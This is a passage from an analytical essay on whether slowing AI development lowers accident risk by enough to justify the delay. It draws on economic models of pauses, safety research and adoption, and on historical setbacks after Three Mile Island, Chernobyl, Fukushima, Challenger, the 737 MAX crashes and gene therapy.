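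Computing power grows and algorithms improve during a pause, so developers can catch up afterwards. This shortens the certain delay, d, but Bostrom warned that the sudden jump in capabilities could be riskier than steady progress. A measure with a surprisingly small d may therefore also have a small Δp.

He also thought a pause could make people less cautious later. If it came too early, they might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. If people ignored calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, those who had warned of one would lose credibility. Some of the other dangers on his list, such as a recession, political violence and a powerful state apparatus to enforce the pause, would do harm that can't be measured in years of delay.

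Bostrom warned that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban if officials kept extending it. He offered two explanations for how this could happen without anyone planning it. First, people often give far more weight to immediate downsides than to distant ones, so when the date for launching advanced AI arrives, they may postpone it, then do the same on the next date. Second, the people in charge may always be healthy and not very old, so that they personally gain from waiting. By the time they are old, they have been replaced by others with their own reasons to wait. Bostrom thought competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he was more worried about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

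The risk of an overrun therefore depends on who is holding AI back. A leading company that pauses alone can wait only until a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to wait too. A government moratorium can last longer and is more likely to stay in place after it has served its purpose. Bostrom thought this was less likely if officials impose the moratorium for practical technical reasons than if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises AI. He thought an international ban was even more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

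This is a problem for anyone who wants a long slowdown. A company acting alone is unlikely to slow down for longer than planned, but its lead may be only a few months, less than the year or two Amodei wants. The many years Lifland wants would probably require an international agreement, which is where Bostrom saw the greatest risk of the slowdown becoming permanent. Bostrom suggested a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. That might lower q, but it would provide less time. Bostrom did not estimate the probability of any of these overruns.

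### A moratorium that ended

Biologists once paused part of their own research and later resumed it. In the early 1970s, they were learning to combine DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His colleagues feared the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory and persuaded him to stop. In 1974, a US National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked for a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. Biologists disagreed about the moratorium but complied with it.

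In 1975, scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the moratorium. They concluded that most of the research should go ahead under strict guidelines, but that experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes should remain forbidden. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of its funding. Over the following decades the experiments proved mostly safe, and many of the guidelines were gradually relaxed.

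Any research that the guidelines slowed or prevented after the moratorium ended also counts towards d, but AI Impacts did not estimate how much there was. Berg said in 2007 that the scientists had overestimated the risks, although he still thought caution had been sensible because they had no data. If he was right about the risks, the moratorium prevented very little and Δp was close to zero.

The case does show that a moratorium can end and that its rules can loosen as evidence comes in, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens. Even if nine out of ten moratoria overran, this could be the one that ended on time. AI Impacts found two other fields in which scientists disagreed about a possible global danger and some asked for a moratorium: sending radio messages to possible extraterrestrials, and advanced AI in 2023. Neither request led to a moratorium, so these cases provide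 no evidence about how often moratoria overrun.

A halt to AI development might also go differently. The biologists who asked for the moratorium belonged to the field that wanted to resume the work, and they stopped only some experiments. Lawmakers who stopped AI after a public campaign might have less to gain from restarting it. But AI companies and rival countries would have strong commercial and military reasons to press for an end to the halt.

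In the running example, a 10 percent chance of a ten-year overrun was enough to cancel the advantage of caution. We cannot tell from the recombinant DNA moratorium whether the chance for AI is higher or lower than that.

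## How far caution lowers the chance of an accident

The earlier examples used an assumed value of 0.2 for Δp, the amount by which caution lowers the probability of an accident. Estimating Δp requires the hazard rate on each path and the time each path takes.

Suppose the fast path takes three years to reach the benefits, with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year. The accident probability p_F is then 1 − e^(−0.1 × 3), or about 0.26. The cautious path takes four years, and its extra safety work halves the hazard rate to 0.05, so p_C is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 4), or about 0.18. The accident probability falls by less than a third, even though the hazard rate halves, because an accident could also happen in the fourth year. The difference, Δp, is about 0.078, so the extra year reduces the expected delay only if an accident would set AI back by more than 1 ÷ 0.078, or about 13 years. If safety work cuts the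 hazard rate to a quarter instead, the break-even setback is about six years.

| Yearly hazard rate on the cautious path | Accident probability over four years | Risk reduction (Δp) | Break-even setback (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no improvement) | 0.33 | −0.07 | None |
| 0.075 | 0.26 | 0 | None |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 12.8 |
| 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 3.9 |

A one-quarter cut in the hazard rate only makes up for the extra year. If the fast path takes T years and caution adds d years, caution lowers the accident probability only when it cuts the hazard rate by a larger share than d ÷ (T + d). A one-year delay on a ten-year path needs a cut of more than 9 percent, while the same delay on a one-year path needs more than 50 percent. So the sooner the benefits are expected, the more a year of safety work must cut the hazard rate to lower the accident probability. Even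 with perfect safety, shown in the last row, the break-even setback can't fall below 3.9 years in this example, because the fast path has only a 26 percent chance of an accident.

### State hazard and step hazard

These calculations treat all the danger as *state hazard*, which builds up for as long as a model is in the world. If criminals can use a released model to attack hospitals, for example, every month gives them another chance. *Step hazard* is the danger that comes with each move to a stronger model, however long the move takes, such as the danger that a new model breaks out of its test environment the first time anyone runs it. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, traced the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

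Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months. This adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it can't reduce the total hazard unless safety also improves. Suppose half of the fast path's hazard in the example is state hazard, at 0.05 per year for three years, and the other half is 0.15 of step hazard. Stretching the path to four years raises the total hazard from 0.3 to 0.35 and the probability of an accident from 26 to 30 percent.

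The same safety work also justifies a longer delay when more of the danger is step hazard, which comes from the advances themselves. If the cautious path halves both kinds of hazard, the sum is 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.175. The accident probability is then 16 percent and the break-even setback is about 10 years, compared with 13 when all the danger was state hazard. If it were all step hazard, the break-even setback would be about eight years.

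Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, go further and argue that faster technological development usually lowers risk. They add up the danger over levels of technology rather than over years. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so moving faster reduces the risk from every level. Staying forever at a level with even a small hazard makes a catastrophe certain eventually. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one standoff would presumably end in disaster.

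This argument assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which safety policies and tools improve over time regardless of what happens to technology. The hazard rate is then the technology level divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the hazards of all future years add up to 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14 percent. If technology grows faster than 1 + t, the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

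Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) study human extinction and comparable permanent losses from technology in general. In a revised abstract, they state their conclusion more carefully: once some risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. For AI accidents, the effect of slowing down depends largely on what makes safety improve. Legislation, security upgrades and inspector training take calendar time, so a slower path gets more of them done before each advance. But a slower path also delays safety methods that researchers can develop only by studying stronger models.

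### Safety knowledge as a stock

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, included both hazards and safety research in one model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50 percent of computing power going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

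Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against both kinds of hazard:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of advance) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of every model from then on. This assumes that the methods researchers learn on today's model keep protecting people from later, stronger ones. Gan also tried a version in which half of that knowledge is lost.

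How fast the stock grows depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in units of hazard. Gan inferred a value from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under strict safety reviews. Gan represented the reviews as a 12-month pause at the start, with the usual amount of safety research. A 75 percent chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386 over the whole period, and a 40 percent chance to 0.511. The pause produces this fall if each month of research removes 8.3 percent of later hazard. After a year, 36 percent of the later hazard remains, or 0.493, and the waiting adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511.

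Waiting adds so little risk because the first model is not yet very dangerous. In this scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. A pause near the end adds more risk because the existing model is already dangerous, and it prevents less because little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. With the usual amount of safety research, pausing after about month 16 raises the total risk.

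More computing power speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. If the company gives safety research all of its computing power, 20 times the usual share, knowledge grows only 2.7 times as fast, and halving the hazard takes 2.9 months instead of eight.

Gan used these figures to test two limits that a regulator might promise: a cap on the monthly hazard and a maximum delay of 12 months to any stage of development. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap. Getting below the cap would require halving the hazard 5.8 times, which takes 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan inferred, no policy can meet both limits.

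### Why a late start can be cheap

A company that gives all its computing power to safety makes no progress on capabilities, but growth in computing power largely keeps this from pushing the total time far beyond 30 months. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Suppose a company starts with 100 units and, at full speed, spends 50 of them on capability research in the first month. If it starts that research a year late, it has 400 units and needs only an eighth of them to do the same work. The same holds in every later month, so the company can repeat the full-speed path exactly, one year behind, and give the other seven eighths to safety.

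Gan calls this policy learn-then-replay. In its strictest form, the company spends a year entirely on safety and then puts all the computing power it can spare into safety while it catches up. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose all the value they would have received in the first two years. Over five years they lose only 13 percent, because most of the value comes later, after computing power and model quality have grown.

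The 8 percent figure is cautious because it assumes that the productivity of safety research is only 0.69 times the inferred value, the lowest level at which this policy keeps both promises. The 75 percent figure uses the full value. If both used the full value, the risks would be 2 percent and 75 percent. If the regulator could be sure of that productivity, a version that takes less value from customers would be enough. The company would spend 7.5 months entirely on safety, customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would again be 8 percent.

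Gan also calculated the effect of slowing down if safety research achieves nothing. A permanent limit on capability research that stretches the 18 months to 30 raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more computing power and moves through the most dangerous levels faster. That result holds only if each step is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes steps more dangerous, the catch-up could cancel the gain, which is the danger Bostrom saw in a sudden jump after a pause.

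Even a strict limit on the monthly hazard can raise the total risk of an accident. When Gan cut the productivity of safety research to a quarter, while keeping the full-speed risk at 75 percent, enforcing such a limit by slowing development raised the risk to 95 percent. Each month was safer, but development took so many more months that the risk over the whole path, which is what matters for p_C, increased.

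### Applying the method to survivable accidents

Gan's numbers can't be used in the inequality for setbacks, because the catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The inputs are also judgments rather than measurements, and other people's judgments differ widely. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent, though for less precisely defined outcomes.

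The method does carry over. In Gan's model, when the company resumes the same path after a pause, pausing lowers the total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the rate at which safety research reduces later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still with the current model. All three can refer to accidents that society would survive. Take the fast path from before, with 0.15 of state hazard and 0.15 of step hazard ahead, and let developers pause for a year before they start on it. Standing still costs 0.05 per year, so m has to exceed 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or one sixth. This means that the year's work has to remove about 15 percent of the later hazard before it lowers the risk at all. To justify the delay, it has to remove much more.

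| Share of later hazard that a year's work removes | Accident probability with the pause | Break-even setback (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | None |
| 25% | 0.24 | 42 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 11 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 5 |

If an accident would set AI back ten years, a one-year pause for safety research has to remove about 54 percent of the later hazard to avoid delaying AI's benefits on average. If the research would remove only a quarter of the hazard, the pause would make AI safer but delay its benefits on average.

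There is little evidence for choosing one row over another. Anthropic fixed 18,000 security issues during its delay, but how much hazard this removed depends on how many issues remained and how many could have led to a serious accident. Developers may also offset part of the gain by taking more risks. Binder warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, because selfish developers would be willing to take larger gambles. The same could happen with smaller accidents if better safeguards encouraged companies to release riskier products.

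In Bostrom's model of extinction risk, the longest worthwhile delays come when safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow. Very fast progress favours launching early because a few months of delay are enough, and very slow progress also favours it because waiting achieves too little.

People also disagree about the best time for safety work. Amodei's comparison with studying bacteria implies that safety research becomes more productive as models improve. Bostrom similarly favours moving quickly to advanced capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year's pause is at the start, even if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. A much later pause is better only if half the early knowledge is also lost by the end. The best start is then about month nine,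 which lowers the risk by three percentage points more than pausing at the start. On these assumptions, pausing in the wrong month raises the risk much less than not pausing at all.

### Learning by waiting

Time can also lower the risk by revealing harms, as in the model of a slower rollout mentioned earlier. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) describe an economy whose sectors can each switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to get rid of AI chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

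In their main example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and each sector using the technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to stop using it. By their formula, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and to speed up adoption as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year.

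If growth is 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. One reason to adopt slowly is that a technology that improves faster can also do more damage. Another is that, in the model, a short delay matters little when the long-run gains are large. The second reason is weak when the benefits are cures, because a patient who dies during the delay gets nothing from faster growth afterwards.

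In this model, the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so slow adoption only reduces the number of sectors harmed. That can still lower the chance of an accident that provokes a backlash, because a failure in a few sectors might not provoke one, while the same failure across the whole economy probably would.

### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. They chose this partly for simplicity and acknowledged that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans (not the Li Gan of the previous model) showed that this choice matters a great deal. He called their assumption "lab learning" and compared it with learning by doing,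 in which harms show up only when people use AI.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows how learning from use can justify starting. Suppose an AI system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 1 per year, and a 30 percent chance of causing a net loss of 3 per year. The first year of use brings 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average. But if that year reveals whether the system is safe, people can keep using a safe system and stop using a harmful one, so the second year brings 0.7 on average. The two-year total is 0.5, so starting at once is better than never using the system.

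Suppose people wait a year while a laboratory tests the system, and then use it if the tests find nothing. Waiting would be worth 0.7 if the tests were perfect, compared with 0.5 for starting at once, but only 0.25 if they missed half of all harmful systems. The two policies are worth the same when the tests catch about 78 percent of harmful systems. People can therefore disagree about whether to wait just because they disagree about how good the tests are.

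The choice also depends on whether people can stop using the system once they start. If they can't, starting at once is worth −0.2 a year, or −0.4 in total, and waiting is clearly better. Gans found more generally that learning by doing favours faster adoption when adoption is reversible. When it is irreversible, people who expect AI to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly than they otherwise would. Mildly pessimistic people may still want a little early use, because it could show them that they were wrong.

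Gans thought laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions use it. Tests can also make AI look worse than it is. Students might lose motivation at first when AI can do their homework, but later gain from personal tutoring.

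Gans's model doesn't include a backlash. In the model, when use reveals a harm, people stop using the harmful system and lose nothing else. But an accident that reveals a harm may also turn the public against safe systems. In the two-year example, early use has a 30 percent chance of ending this way. Losing 1.7 years of benefits to such a backlash would cancel the 0.5 years gained by starting at once, since 0.3 × 1.7 is about 0.5. Learning by use is therefore most attractive where failures are likely to be small and easy to reverse. Developers can learn from a chatbot's bad travel advice without much harm, but few people would want to learn about the flaws of an AI system that runs a power grid from its failures.

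### A speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns about some dangers by scaling up and about others as time passes. Some side effects may appear only after many people have used the technology for long enough, so neither a large, hasty release nor a long wait at small scale would uncover them.

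The regulator in this model faces a company that knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does. The company may also gain more than society if things go well, or suffer less if they go badly. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were scaling up the technology itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as evidence comes in.

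They proved that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and wants within the model's assumptions. The cap stops a reckless company from going too fast. If the company stays below the cap, it probably knows something worrying. It cares less about the harm than society does, so society should welcome the restraint. This supports Leicht's preference for choosing a speed and adjusting it over halting and then restarting.

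Koh and Sanguanmoo also showed that, of the policies with this guarantee, only the adaptive limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. A regulator that follows it would raise the limit when the evidence is reassuring, which would reduce the chance of an overrun. But real officials may behave differently from the regulator in the model, which has no career to protect and bears no special blame for an accident.

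The same approach works when people can use the time to repair dangers as well as discover them. Koh and Sanguanmoo assumed that a harmful technology can become safe at some rate, through safety research or new laws, and that repairs get harder as the technology spreads. Waiting at a small scale then gives people time to discover dangers while they are easier to repair, but the result does not determine how low the limit on scale should be. A regulator who expects most flaws to show up in tests would hold the technology at a small scale for longer than one who expects to find them only through use.

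## How long past accidents set a technology back

In the running example, caution brings the benefits sooner only if an accident would set AI back by more than five years. AI has a short history, so most of the evidence about the setback length, L, comes from other technologies. People cite nuclear power most often, but it is the hardest case to interpret because the American industry was already shrinking before the Three Mile Island accident.

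### Measuring a setback

Severity is the share of normal progress that a backlash removes, and multiplying it by the length of the backlash gives the progress lost. If progress runs 60 percent below normal for five years, the technology loses 0.6 × 5 = 3 years. If progress then runs 20 percent above normal for another five years, perhaps because investors return, the technology regains 0.2 × 5 = 1 year, and the setback is two years. In general,

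setback length = severity × duration − time regained by catching up

The recovery time in this example is five years because progress has then returned to its normal rate, although the technology is still three years behind. A formal ban might have covered only the first year, with nervous investors and slow licensing responsible for the rest. The same events can therefore be described as a one-year ban, a five-year slump or a two-year setback, but only the setback belongs in the inequality.

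The setback also depends on how close a benefit was to arriving when the accident happened. A treatment that needed one more year of normal work would take 2.5 years at 40 percent of the normal pace, so it would arrive 1.5 years late. A treatment that needed two more years would remain unfinished throughout the slump and would not benefit from the later catch-up.

| Work remaining at the accident (years at normal pace) | Arrival (years after the accident) | Setback (years) |
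|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 10 | 2 |

Normal progress is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the accident. Most disagreements about nuclear power are about this estimate.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The control panel did not show the operators that the valve was open, and about half the core melted before anyone closed it. Little radiation escaped. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, put the dose to people within 16 kilometres at about 0.08 millisieverts, compared with about 2 millisieverts that a European receives from natural sources each year. Yet no new reactor construction began in the United States for about 30 years.

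That does not make L 30 years, because reactor orders had fallen sharply before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to 28 in 1974, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. In the four years before the accident, they were 4, 3, 4 and 2. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, as Koomey and Hultman (2011) pointed out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*.

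If utilities had kept ordering at the 1973 rate for those 30 years, they would have ordered 1,260 reactors. At the average rate of 1975–78, they would have ordered about 98. If they had cancelled those, as they did the reactors they ordered from 1974 onwards, they would have completed none. The estimated loss from the 30-year gap therefore ranges from very large to zero, depending on which years count as normal.

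Utilities had planned for electricity use to grow by about 7 percent a year, but growth fell to around 3 percent after the 1973 oil shock. By September 1974, they had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. By 1975, generating capacity exceeded peak demand by 35 percent, compared with their usual target of 15 to 20 percent. Interest rates climbed to about 20 percent around the time of the accident. This especially hurt nuclear plants, which are expensive to build and earn nothing until they are finished.

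Green's *Did Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima kill nuclear power?* quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who points to a Business Week cover story on the collapse of American reactor sales, published three months before the Three Mile Island accident. Green edits an anti-nuclear newsletter and so has reason to blame economics for the decline, but government figures also show that it began before the accident. Of the 124 reactor cancellations on record by 2003, 53 came before 1979.

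The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the reasons utilities gave for cancelling 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Utilities cited lower forecasts of demand in about half the cases and trouble raising money in 44. Changing regulations contributed to 37 cancellations, but no utility gave them as the only reason. The agency warned that a stated reason might not be the real one. However, utilities also cancelled 39 planned fossil-fuel plants, which fear of radiation can't explain.

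The Three Mile Island accident still had effects of its own. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months, then required approved evacuation plans before licensing a plant. Utilities cancelled 48 reactors in 1979–82, compared with 37 in 1975–78. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island did not restart until 1985, Physics Today reported.

The estimated effect also depends on which stage of development a study measures. Reactor orders collapsed about five years before the accident, but regulators were still issuing construction permits for reactors from the earlier boom, 15 in 1977 and 13 in 1978. They issued two in 1979 and none after that, so a study of permits would date the collapse to the time of the accident. Csereklyei used construction starts and found a strong effect in the United States that lasted until her data ended in 2009. The result held when she allowed for interest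 rates and inflation, but she did not account for the industry's excess capacity.

Electricity output is a closer measure of the benefit people wanted from nuclear power. Output from American reactors grew by about 35 billion kilowatt-hours a year for three years, reaching 276 billion in 1978. At that pace, it would have reached 380 billion in 1981, but it did not reach that level until 1985, about four years late. Weak demand and high interest rates also slowed construction in those years, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island probably caused only part of the delay.

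For reactors that utilities had already ordered, an estimated setback of one to four years seems reasonable. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. The effect on reactors that utilities might have ordered later is much harder to estimate. Koomey and Hultman thought the other causes together mattered more than the accident, but doubted that anyone would ever know exactly how much each contributed.

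### Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. It is more likely than Three Mile Island to have set nuclear power back worldwide, and two statistical studies have looked for such an effect.

Csereklyei studied reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. To decide how long each accident's effect lasted in each country, she tried every possible combination of end dates for three accidents, which took 30,504 regressions per country, and kept the combination that fitted best. When she pooled the countries, Three Mile Island had no significant worldwide effect, but Chernobyl reduced construction by 56 percent, or by 42 percent when she allowed for a general downward trend. She reported the 56 percent fall as 82 percent, but she measured construction in logarithms, so her coefficient of −0.82 means a fall of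 1 − e^(−0.82).

The effect ended in China in 1995, in India in 1999 and in South Korea in 2005. In Belgium, Canada, Germany and several other countries, it was still present when the data ended. Japan showed no negative effect. Multiplying the size of the loss by its duration gives a rough length for the setback. A 42 percent loss for nine years, as in China, is a setback of about four years, and a 56 percent loss for 23 years is a setback of about 13 years.

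These lengths are uncertain, partly because choosing the best-fitting end date for each country makes it easy to mistake other events for the effect of an accident. By the same method, a 1969 reactor accident at Lucens in Switzerland appears to have held back construction in China until 2004, a result Csereklyei herself called highly questionable. Chernobyl appears to have held back construction in France until 2009, but France already got about two thirds of its electricity from reactors by the mid-1980s and had little need for more. Most countries also started no reactors in most years, so any percentage fall is imprecise.

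In the preliminary paper *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) counted operating reactors in 34 countries. After Chernobyl, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year than before, a fall of roughly 80 percent. An 80 percent fall lasting 38 years would be a setback of about 30 years. Democracies accounted for most of the fall.

They multiplied 0.301 reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years to estimate that Chernobyl had prevented 389 reactors, more than the 363 operating in 1985. Satellite measurements showed that air pollution in nearby cities fell after a nuclear plant opened. From these measurements, they estimated that each missing plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life, or 318 million years in total. They asked readers not to take this total literally.

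The study compares growth before and after 1986 with no control group, so it attributes to Chernobyl everything else that changed at about that time, including a collapse in oil prices. It also counts retirements of old reactors as slower growth, and reactor startups reflect decisions made many years earlier. The paper suggests that the United States lost 173 reactors after Chernobyl, but American utilities had placed their last successful order in 1973, so growth was going to stop even without the accident. The number of operable reactors was still rising after Chernobyl, from 101 at the end of 1986 to 112 four years later.

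The study offers better evidence on why a backlash might last. Companies that sold coal, oil and gas stood to gain from public fear of reactors. In the decade after the accident, their campaign donations in the United States rose by about 49 percent relative to other firms' donations, though this estimate is imprecise. Members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the mining unions gave more speeches against it.

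Makarin and colleagues also found that the slowdown left democracies with older reactors, which have more incidents. A backlash can therefore make a second accident more likely, which matters if the comparison allows for more than one accident.

### Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami cut off the power that cooled the Fukushima Daiichi reactors in Japan, and three of them melted down. The country's other reactors closed for inspection one after another, and none ran from September 2013 to August 2015. By 2025, utilities had restarted only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident. With about three quarters of them idle for 14 years, Japan lost more than ten years' worth of nuclear electricity.

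The effect elsewhere was much smaller. Germany closed eight reactors within months and the last of the others in 2023. But Power Magazine's *What Worldwide Nuclear Growth Slowdown?* found that by the end of 2011 the accident had barely changed the list of reactors in operation or planned worldwide. Global output fell, then recovered to a record 2,702 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). Recovery took up to 14 years, but the setback was shorter because output had hardly grown in the years before the accident.

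The recovery also happened mostly elsewhere. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counted ten reactor construction starts in 2025, nine of them by China. Chinese or Russian designs accounted for 94 percent of the past decade's starts. An American or German manufacturer could reasonably say that its industry never recovered.

Japan's shutdown also shows how a backlash can lead to deaths. Power companies replaced the reactors with fossil fuels and electricity prices rose, so people used less energy. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that the higher prices increased deaths in very cold weather. In an earlier brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation after the accident and projected 130 from radiation. If their results held for the whole country, higher prices would have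 killed more people than the accident within about four years.

### The Space Shuttle and the 737 MAX

Some technologies return much sooner. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 because a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed in the cold. NASA redesigned the joint and flew the shuttle again in September 1988, 32 months later.

The Challenger accident grounded the Shuttle for less than three years, but spacecraft waiting for a launch were delayed longer. NASA had planned to launch the Hubble Space Telescope in October 1986 and launched it in April 1990, three and a half years late. Not all of that delay was due to Challenger, because the software for controlling the telescope from the ground would not have been ready in 1986. The Galileo probe should have reached Jupiter in December 1988. After the accident, NASA decided that the powerful rocket stage meant to send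 it there was too dangerous to carry on the Shuttle, so Galileo had to take a longer route and arrived in December 1995, seven years late.

The loss of Columbia in February 2003 led to a similar delay. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing at launch. The Shuttle flew again after 29 months, but more foam came loose on that flight, and NASA waited another year before the next one. A connecting module for the International Space Station was due to launch in February 2004 but didn't launch until October 2007. The schedule was already tight before the accident, so the module might well have been late anyway.

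Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software acting on a faulty sensor reading forced the nose down. Regulators grounded the model worldwide. The American regulator let it fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, once Boeing had changed the software.

Boeing delivered 580 aircraft of the 737 family in 2018, then 127, 43 and 263 in the next three years. The shortfall of 1,307 equals 2.3 years of deliveries at the 2018 rate. However, the COVID pandemic would have reduced deliveries in 2020 and 2021 even without the crashes. Deliveries of Airbus's competing A320 family were 31 and 25 percent lower in those two years than in 2019. If Boeing's would have fallen by the same percentages, the crashes account for a shortfall of about 990 aircraft, or 1.7 years of deliveries at the 2018 rate.

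Airbus is an imperfect control because it may have won some of Boeing's customers. Still, the comparison removes more than half a year of delay that had nothing to do with the crashes. The setback also affected Boeing rather than the public, since airlines flew other aircraft and few passengers had to wait.

### Gene therapy

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disease, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a corrective gene. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules, and in January 2000 it stopped the university's gene therapy trials.

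Other trials continued, and that April doctors in Paris reported the first clear success, in infants born without a working immune system. Some of the Paris patients later developed leukaemia, and in January 2003 the FDA suspended nearly 30 trials that used similar methods. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017.

The setback was shorter than the 13 years between Gelsinger's death and the European approval. In 1999 nobody had a reliable way to deliver genes safely, and finding one would have taken years even if he had lived. His death may even have sped up part of that work by making safer viruses a priority. The number of new trials worldwide dipped after 1999 and had roughly recovered by 2006, and the total shortfall was about one year's trials. Lost funding and discouraged researchers could have caused a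 longer delay. If they had halved the pace of progress for a decade, the setback would have been five years, though this is a guess at an upper limit.

### The cases compared

The setbacks in this table are approximate, and most of them include some delay that the accident did not cause.

| Accident | Formal stop | Time to recovery | Estimated setback | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
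| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | 10 months for operating licences | Output by 1982; new construction about 30 years | 1–4 years for reactors on order; unknown for later ones | Weak demand, excess capacity, high interest rates |
| Chernobyl, effect on other countries, 1986 | None in most countries | 9–19 years in three Asian countries; over 23 in some others | 4–13 years where there was an effect | Cheap oil; France had enough reactors |
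| Fukushima, effect in Japan, 2011 | No reactors running 2013–15 | Not yet complete | Over 10 years of output | Ageing reactors, costly upgrades |
| Fukushima, effect worldwide, 2011 | Closures in a few countries | Up to 14 years for output | Probably a few years at most | Growth in China |
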